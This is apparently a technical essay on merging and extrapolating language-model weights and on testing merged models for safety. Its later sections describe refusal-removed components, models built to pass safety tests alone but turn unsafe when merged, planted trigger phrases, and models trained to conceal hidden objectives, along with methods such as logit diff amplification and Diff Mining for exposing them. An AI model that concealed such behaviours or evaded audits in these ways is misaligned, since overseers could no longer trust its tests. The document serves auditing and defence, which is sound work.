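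Zheng and colleagues tried ExPO on twelve public models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. They chose $\alpha$ from 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, using prompts from a development set and a reward model that had not been used to train any of the twelve. They then tested the chosen setting on other benchmarks. All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares responses with a fixed set of answers. The average gain in win rate was 4.4 percentage points, or 2.1 points after correcting for the judge's preference for longer responses. For the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2, the correction reduced the gain from 10.1 points to 2.4.

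In controlled experiments, Zheng and colleagues trained models on different amounts of the same preference data, in which the preferred responses tended to be longer. For a model trained on 40% of the data, extrapolating with even a very small $\alpha$ made responses much longer without a lasting gain in reward. A model trained on 20% gained more, with its length-corrected win rate rising from 12.9% to 21.3%, compared with 17.3% for the model trained on all the data. Training the 20% model for longer or at a higher learning rate reduced the benefit of extrapolation, possibly because the model was then nearer its peak or had learned more of the length bias.

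The direction also has to come from a suitable pair of models. With the same values of $\alpha$, extrapolating between instruction-tuned models from two different bases caused collapse, and extrapolating from a base model through its instruction-tuned version lowered the reward. Pairs tuned separately from the same base did not benefit either, because the difference between their weights does not come from training that turned one model into a better version of the other.

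Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) got better results with the second kind of pair in *Extrapolation Merging*. They fine-tuned four base models on instructions, extrapolated with the same range of $\alpha$, and found higher average benchmark scores in most cases. For one version of Qwen2-7B, the average rose from 67.6 to 70.9, but all of that gain came from GSM8K, where the score rose from 41.6 to 58.3. The changes on the other four tests cancelled out. They also chose the checkpoints and coefficients using the same benchmarks they reported, so the scores are probably too high.

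Larger steps damage the model. When Hu and colleagues raised $\lambda$ above 1 for Gemma 3 12B, its IFEval score fell from 77.1 to 75.4 at 1.1, 58.8 at 1.5 and 10.3 at 2.0. Accuracy on the hardest MATH problems was 0.6% at 2.0. Their $\lambda$ of 1.5 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.5, which is within the range that ExPO uses. But Hu and colleagues extended the whole change from the base model, while ExPO extends only the last stage of training, which usually moves the weights much less. A coefficient multiplies a particular weight change, so a value that is safe for one pair of models may be unsafe for another.

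### When merged models write degenerate text

A merged model can score well on average and still break down in some of its responses. Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, studied sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used task arithmetic, TIES and DARE combined with TIES to adjust models to different human preferences, both interpolating between the original models and extrapolating beyond them. They found localised text degeneration even where overall performance seemed to improve. Keeping coefficients between 0 and 1 is therefore not enough to prevent it, and neither is using a larger model or one of the newer merging methods.

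Degenerate text usually repeats itself or stops making sense. In an extreme case from the MOD study, averaging the weights of the two Alpaca components with coefficients of 5 and −4 produced a response that kept repeating one word. MOD still produced readable text with the same coefficients. Milder failures are harder to notice, like those of the composites described earlier that finished a program and then continued with gibberish.

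An average score can easily hide such failures. Suppose a model's responses score 7 out of 10 on average. After merging, 97% of them average 7.3, but the other 3% are nonsense and score zero. The overall average still rises to 7.08, so the merge looks like an improvement.

### Reward scores and human judgements

Most of these sweeps rely on reward models or on language models as judges. Both make mistakes that can inflate a composite's score. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards alone do not prove that a method is better. In the ExPO results, for example, longer responses scored higher whether or not they were more useful.

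A different reward model is useful for the final test only if it has different faults. Two reward models trained on similar comparisons may both score long or confident answers too highly. Zheng and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between length-corrected AlpacaEval and human rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. But that correlation comes from comparing many different models, and it may be weaker among versions of one model when the developer has picked the version with the highest automatic score.

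### A procedure for choosing coefficients

1. Before running anything, choose separate measures for the target behaviour, the side effects and fluency. For a safety component, these could be the share of harmful requests refused, the share of harmless requests refused together with accuracy on ordinary tasks, and the share of responses that repeat themselves, run on or stop too early. A single weighted score would let a gain on one measure hide a loss on another.
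2. Divide the prompts into a set for choosing the coefficients and a set for the final test. Both should cover the prompt formats that users will meet, because interference varies with the format.
3. Start with a small grid that includes the original models. For one coefficient, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are enough to begin with. Add values wherever a measure changes sharply between neighbours, and also close to the setting that looks best. A good mix for a given user may be far from that user's stated preferences, so the grid should not be limited to values near them.
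4. Look at the worst responses as well as the averages, and count the failures. If none of 300 independent responses fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. For 200 responses, the corresponding figure is 1.5%.
5. Set limits for the side effects and fluency, discard the settings that exceed them, and choose the one with the best target behaviour from the rest. Prefer a setting whose neighbours also pass, since a small error in the coefficient will then do little harm.
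6. Test the chosen setting once on the held-out prompts. The best score from the first set is likely to be too high. With ten equally good settings and independent measurement errors of about 2 points each, the highest score would on average exceed the true value by about 3 points.
7. Ask people to compare a sample of responses from the chosen setting with responses from the best single component, without telling them which is which. Include long responses and those on which the automatic measures disagree.
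8. If users can change the coefficients, fix a permitted range within the tested values and enforce it on the server. Test the ends of the range and combinations of extreme values, and reject negative coefficients unless reversing an objective is intended and tested. Repeat the tests after any change to a component, the base model, the sampling method or the prompt template.

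## Checking a composite for unsafe and hidden behaviour

A coefficient sweep covers only the behaviours that the developer thought to measure. Safety evaluations likewise miss behaviour that they weren't designed to detect, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) notes. Developers of a composite may also be tempted to skip some of the testing and rely on the components' safety results.

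### What tests of the components establish

A safety test measures how often a component fails when it runs alone, at full strength, on the test's prompts. How well this rate predicts the composite's failure rate depends on how the developer combines the components. Suppose a question has three possible answers, two harmless and one harmful, and two components each give the harmful answer 0.1% of the time but prefer different harmless ones.

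| | Answer A | Answer B | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 99.9% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Component 2 | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Average of probabilities | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% |
| Equal-weight product | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The average keeps the failure rate at 0.1%. An average over whole responses never fails more often than its worst component, but a product can. Here, each component assigns almost no probability to the other's most likely answer, so under the product the harmful answer ends up as likely as either of the harmless ones.

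Adding full shifts can also make a harmful response common in the composite when it is rare in each component, if the components agree in making it more likely. Suppose the base model gives a harmful response a probability of one in a million, and two components each raise it to one in a thousand without changing the relative probabilities of other responses. The composite's score for the harmful response is 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.000001 = 1, about the same as the total score of all other responses. The composite therefore gives the harmful response about half the time, although either component alone would probably not produce it in 300 test samples.

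I chose extreme numbers here to show what the arithmetic permits.

When weights are merged, no formula gives the merged model's probabilities from those of its components. Testing the components is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and identifies components that nobody should use, but good results cannot show that the composite is safe. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that models can be deliberately designed to pass safety tests individually but form an unsafe model when merged.

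### Merging with an unsafe component

Most unsafe merges are probably accidents. Hammoud and colleagues, who warned in 2024 that "one bad model spoils the bunch", found that simply merging specialist models into a safety-tuned one makes it less safe. To prevent this, they generated synthetic safety data and used it to optimise each merge.

Later work shows that the results depend more on the conditions. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merges by combining each of three safety-tuned models with either a mathematics component or a component whose makers had removed its refusals. They used four merging methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1. They tested every merge on 400 harmful requests and counted a response as a failure only if two separate classifiers labelled it harmful.

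| Starting model | Failures before merging | With the mathematics component | With the refusal-removed component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

For Qwen and Llama, failures rose steadily with the coefficient of the refusal-removed component. Mistral had weak refusals to begin with, and the harmless mathematics component damaged it about as much as the refusal-removed component did. The apparent improvement from adding the mathematics component to Qwen and Llama was mostly a scoring error on requests involving copyright.

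The four merging methods agreed to within 3.5 percentage points. Each merge added only one task vector, so TIES had no opposing signs to resolve, which helps explain the agreement. The safety-tuned model was also the starting point, so its safety training stayed in the sum at full strength. The method matters much more when the safe model is one of several components being merged, as the LED-Merging results below show.

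Fixed requests also did not reliably predict how well the merges resisted requests adapted to get past refusals. Qwen's and Llama's mathematics merges looked about equally safe on the fixed requests, but the researchers' adapted requests succeeded roughly three times as often on Qwen's merges. The unmerged Qwen model was at least as vulnerable to their main automated search, so merging had preserved an existing weakness. A developer who runs such tests should also test the starting model, to avoid attributing its weaknesses to merging.

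### What happens to broad misalignment

Tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions too, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested whether this effect persists after merging. They took adapters tuned on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice, both of which cause emergent misalignment, and merged them either with each other or with a harmless adapter scaled to the same size.

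| Model and partner | Partner's share: 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, harmless partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

For a misaligned partner, 100% means that the merge misbehaves as often as linear interpolation between its two components' rates predicts. For a harmless partner, 100% means that the merge misbehaves as often as the original misaligned model. When both components have the same fault, the merge therefore keeps nearly all of it, even though they learned it from different subjects. In this setting, a harmless partner with an equal share removes almost all of the fault, far more than the half that simple proportion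 would suggest.

Merging removes less of the narrow harm than of the broad misalignment. With a harmless partner at a share of 0.4, the Qwen medical model kept 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across four misaligned adapters and seven shares, the narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 cases, and the reverse never happened. A tester who asks only general questions may therefore conclude that merging has made the model safe when it still gives dangerous answers about medicine. Raising the coefficient again would presumably bring back the broad behaviour too, since merging only shrinks the weight change that causes it.

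Zhou and Rodolà also found an ability that merging failed to produce. They studied adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activations. In 23.7% of attempts, an adapter trained on two such tasks together named a secret word that the other model was hiding, although it had not been trained to do so. Neither single-task adapter exceeded 9.5%, and merges of the two reached only 6.2% to 12.6%. The best weighted sum of the two single-task adapters' weight changes reproduced just 37% of the jointly trained adapter's weight change, measured by squared length. Safety tests on a model trained on the mixed data are therefore a poor substitute for tests on a merge, and a developer has to test whichever one will be released.

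All these experiments merged low-rank adapters, most of them tuned on one narrow subject. Whole models with broader training may behave differently.

### Merging methods designed to keep safety

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, try to keep the weights that matter for safety out of the way of the others. For each task, they score every weight by its size multiplied by the slope of the loss, averaged over example questions:

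$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|\theta \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)\big|$$

Each weight's score approximates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. The method computes this score in both the base model and each component, and keeps the weights that rank highly in both. It then drops any weight kept for more than one component, and adds what remains of each task vector to the base model.

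The table shows their merges of a general assistant, a mathematics model and a code model, all based on Llama 3 8B. The first two columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | HarmBench (lower is better) | SORRY-Bench (lower is better) | GSM8K | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 21.5 | 18.7 | 81.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics component | 42.0 | 50.6 | 79.0 | – |
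| Code component | 61.3 | 90.4 | – | 33.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 32.0 | 38.4 | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| TIES | 41.3 | 46.4 | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| Model Stock | 23.3 | 17.8 | 52.9 | 47.8 |
| LED-Merging | 20.8 | 10.4 | 52.4 | 44.6 |

LED-Merging was the safest of the merges and slightly safer than the general assistant alone. On HarmBench it was only slightly safer than Model Stock, a much simpler method that did a little better at mathematics and code. The paper's abstract says LED-Merging preserves 95% of utility and gives its GSM8K score as an example. That score is only 66% of the mathematics component's, and the general assistant scored higher without any merging.

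The Mistral 7B results show the drawback more clearly. Merging an assistant with a mathematics model by this method cut successful harmful requests to 16%, from 55% for the assistant and 46% for the mathematics model. But the merge scored 50.3 on GSM8K, against 50.2 for the assistant and 75.4 for the mathematics model, so it kept almost none of the added mathematical skill. Task arithmetic kept more, scoring 60.9, but did not improve safety. None of the study's benchmarks measures needless refusals, so it is hard to tell whether the drop in successful harmful requests reflects better judgement or a general reluctance or inability to answer.

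A component can also be checked before merging, with less work. Ma, Shi and colleagues compare a safety-tuned model with a copy that has had its refusals removed, and find the main directions in which their weights differ. They then measure how much of a new task vector lies along those directions. In their tests, this distinguished components with removed refusals from components with ordinary skills, without any test prompts. They also outline a repair that deletes the overlapping part of the task vector. Both the check and the repair depend on the unsafe component having lost its refusals in much the same way as the reference copy. The repair does not help if harmless tuning causes damage in other directions, or if the starting model was already fragile.

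Averaging can also protect safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a model's weights from before and after tuning on a new task limits the loss of safety and improves performance on the task. The same operation made models less safe on toxicity in Hu and colleagues' work. The results differ because averaging moves the tuned model towards the earlier one, which had already had safety training in the first case but was the untuned base in the second.

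### Who answers for which setting

Each choice of coefficients gives a different model, and a good safety result for one may not hold for another with similar coefficients. The sharp drop in Hu and colleagues' toxicity scores showed that even a small adjustment warrants a new test.

Who can make that adjustment depends on what the developer releases.

| Release | Who can change the mix | What a safety test covers |
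|---|---|---|
| Merge on the developer's servers | The developer | The version tested |
| Composite on the developer's servers, with user controls | Users, within the range that the server enforces | The settings tested, and by inference those between them |
| Published weights of a merge | Anyone, by merging it again | The original file only |
| Published components | Anyone, with any coefficient, including negative ones | The settings tested, which users need not keep |

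The maker of a component cannot foresee every combination, and the maker of the base model is even further removed. In practice, only the person or company that chooses and deploys the combination can test it, so it makes sense for them to be responsible for it.

European law does not clearly make whoever merges models responsible for checking the result. The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies such a model normally becomes a provider too only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Llama 3.1 8B took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, so the threshold is about 2.4 × 10²³. Merging two components of that size takes around 5 × 10¹⁰ operations, about a five-trillionth of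 the threshold. Even if fine-tuning counts, ten components tuned on a billion tokens each would reach only 0.2% of it. A test based on compute therefore misses almost all merging. The threshold is only indicative, however, and separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, do not depend on training compute.

Despite these difficulties, a composite has the advantage that a developer can remove a component, whereas no simple subtraction removes part of the training data from a jointly trained model. If the system mixes outputs, setting the component's coefficient to zero leaves exactly the system that would have existed without it. If the system is a plain sum of task vectors, subtracting the component's scaled task vector does the same, apart from rounding. A TIES merge has to be rebuilt, because TIES uses all the components together to choose the sign of each parameter's change, and removing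 one may alter that choice.

A developer can also trace a fault by leaving out components. With five components, they can repeat a failing prompt five times, omitting a different component each time. If the failure disappears in only one run, the component omitted in that run is the most likely cause. If it disappears in two runs, the two omitted components probably caused it together, and inspecting either alone might have shown nothing. Replacing a component is as easy as omitting one, but it creates a new composite that needs its own tests.

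### Amplifying what tuning changed

Rare failures are a problem for any test that samples responses. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. In 2025, Aranguri and McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire proposed a shortcut that uses the same arithmetic as proxy tuning. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes the method, now usually called logit diff amplification. It runs the model from before tuning and the model from after tuning side by side, and draws each token from

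$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

When $\alpha$ is above zero, the output exaggerates whatever tuning changed, and the effect compounds with each token. If tuning made each of 20 tokens 1.5 times as likely, then $\alpha = 0.3$ multiplies the probability of the whole response by a further factor of about 11, before renormalising, and $\alpha = 1$ by a further factor of about 3,300.

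Goodfire tried this on three small models.

| Behaviour | Model | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after tuning on data with 5% bad medical advice | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through training | OLMo 2 1B | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A planted phrase, without its trigger | Llama 3 model with a planted behaviour | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

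In the first test, the researchers asked for advice about an unhappy marriage, a topic unrelated to medicine. With amplification, about 90 samples give a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer, compared with 30,000 without it. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, depending on the share of bad data, and helped especially when that share was small.

The second test looked for a change in behaviour before it had fully developed. When asked for a nasty remark about a birthday party, the finished OLMo model complied in 1 of 100 attempts. Ordinary sampling found no sign of this after 5% of the training run, and only 1 case in 300 after 30%. A developer who had amplified the early difference would have had time to stop the run. However, the request was mild, and many of the "harmful" samples are little more than rude.

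For the third test, Goodfire used an existing model trained to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a particular marker appears in the prompt. With amplification, the model produced the phrase without the marker, so a tester would not have needed to guess the marker. But the model occasionally did this even without amplification, as did a second model Goodfire tried. A model trained more carefully to hide the phrase might leave much less to amplify.

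The right value of $\alpha$ depends on how much the two models differ, as the range from 0.3 to 20 shows. The method finds nothing new if $\alpha$ is too low and produces nonsense if it is too high. It also needs the earlier model and its logits, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial system.

Amplified rates say nothing directly about how often users will meet the behaviour. A tester can correct for this in principle, because both models' probabilities are known for every sample. Write $p$ for the ordinary model and $q$ for the amplified one. The true rate is then

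$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{harm}}(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{harm}}(y)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The amplified sampler must be able to produce every harmful response that the ordinary model can, so the tester has to sample without cutting off unlikely tokens. For long responses the ratios vary enormously and the estimate becomes noisy. Ordinary sampling on the prompts where amplification found something is often the simpler check.

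For a composite that adds logit shifts to a base, amplification needs no new software. If the composite's logits are $\ell_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i(\ell_i - \ell_0)$ and the comparison model is the base, the amplified logits are

$$\ell_0 + (1+\alpha)\sum_i \lambda_i(\ell_i - \ell_0)$$

This is the same composite with every coefficient raised by the same factor. Comparing the composite with a version that lacks component $j$ raises only $\lambda_j$. For a merge, the tester runs the merged network alongside either the base or a merge without the suspect component. The second comparison is more useful when several components have changed the model substantially, because their intended changes would otherwise obscure the rare one.

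### Reading the difference without generating text

Amplification works only if the exaggerated tokens become likely enough to appear. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) avoid this limitation in *Diff Mining* by examining the logit differences directly. They feed both models the same ordinary text, typically the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web pages. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose logits increased most after tuning. The tokens that appear on the most lists help identify what the model was tuned on. For instance, tuning on documents about baking may raise the logit for "cake" even on a page about something else.

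The hardest test case for Diff Mining was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, which further training had taught it to conceal. In earlier exercises with such a model, some teams failed to work out its hidden objective even after tens of hours. A single pass of Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin" were both near the top. One planted belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it is unsuitable, and another involved the programming language Kotlin.

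These tokens are only clues, and some give little information. The list links the word "math" to a belief that reward models like responses reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult, which nobody would guess from the word alone. So an auditor still has to question the model about each subject. The results also depend on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text brought out colour words, which pointed to a belief about Spanish answers, and school mathematics problems brought out a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

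Kocher and colleagues also sort the differences into topics by grouping tokens that tend to rise together. On a model tuned on false facts about both baking and computer code, one topic contained baking words and another mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from headings in the training documents. For a composite, the topics could show which changes belong together, and a topic that matches none of the known components would be worth investigating.

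The method needs logits from both models and a shared vocabulary. In the paper's experiments, it beat a method based on internal activations at every mixture of tuning data and ordinary text. The paper doesn't compare it with amplification, which Anthropic used in a 2025 safety evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the paper cites.

### How hard the test models are

Researchers can measure how well these methods work only on models whose hidden behaviours they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a particular country, and not to disclose it when asked. An automated investigator then tried to find each behaviour with different sets of tools. The behaviours were easier to find in models that had learned them from synthetic documents than in models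 that had learned them from demonstrations. Better training against disclosure made the behaviours harder to find.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviours using Model Diffing* tests two methods on these 56 models. The first splits each layer's weight changes into directions, as the subspace merging methods do, but keeps only the largest one. According to *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, this can keep the planted behaviour while discarding the training that taught the model to hide it. The method clearly beat earlier ones on the models trained on documents, but was close to the baseline on those trained on transcripts of conversations. In a merged model, the largest direction may belong to the strongest component, so it makes more sense to apply the method to each component separately.

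The second method amplifies logit differences, much as Goodfire does, and performed as well as the first. It also worked without the base model, by comparing the tuned model with a reference given a safety prompt. This removes one of the main limits of amplification, though the method still requires logits.

These methods may work less well on accidental behaviours than their success on planted ones suggests. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), tuning on a single subject leaves a constant bias in a model's internal activations, visible even in the first few tokens of unrelated text. An automated investigator with access to this bias did over 30 times as well at identifying specific details of the tuning as one that could only chat with the model. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the bias. Real products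 usually have broad training of that kind, and Diff Mining's tests only partly reproduce it, with at most two parts of ordinary text to one of tuning data.

Finding differences between models is also easier than finding the one that matters. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes automated investigators that compare two models and do better than single-model audits when the change is subtle. On a model with a secret behaviour, they found real differences from the base model but missed the intended one. The post attributes the miss to the test model. That may be right, but an auditor of a real system could not tell such a miss from a clean result.

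### A checklist for evaluating a composite

1. Record exactly what the composite is: the versions of the base and every component, the coefficients, the merging or sampling method, and the prompt template.
2. Find out where each component came from and what its makers trained it on. Reject components with removed refusals unless there is a specific reason to include them. For the rest, measure how far their weight changes overlap with the directions linked to refusal.
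3. Test each component alone, both on general questions and in its own subject. Look for faults that two components share, since a merge is likely to keep those.
4. Test the composite at the settings that users will get, in every prompt format they will meet. Include harmful requests from each component's speciality, because narrow harm can outlast the broad misbehaviour that would have exposed it.
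5. Measure needless refusals and ordinary ability on the same settings. A merge that can no longer follow instructions will also fail to follow harmful ones.
6. Have qualified testers adapt their requests to the composite's refusals, and give them the starting model for comparison. Check a sample of the automatic judge's verdicts by hand. Ma, Shi and colleagues compared theirs with human labels on 100 responses and found 84% agreement.
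7. Amplify the difference between the composite and its base, then between the composite and versions that each lack one component. Start with a small $\alpha$ and raise it until the text stops making sense. Treat whatever appears as a lead, and measure its frequency with ordinary sampling.
8. Run Diff Mining on general web text, on text in the languages users speak and on text from each component's subject. Question the composite about any prominent token that its known training does not explain.
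9. Plant a harmless quirk in a spare component, mix ordinary text into its training data, and ask testers who do not know the quirk to find it in a composite. If they fail, a clean result on the real composite means little.
10. Name the person who approves changes to the mix, and keep a tested version without each component ready, so that removing one in an emergency does not put an untested model into use.
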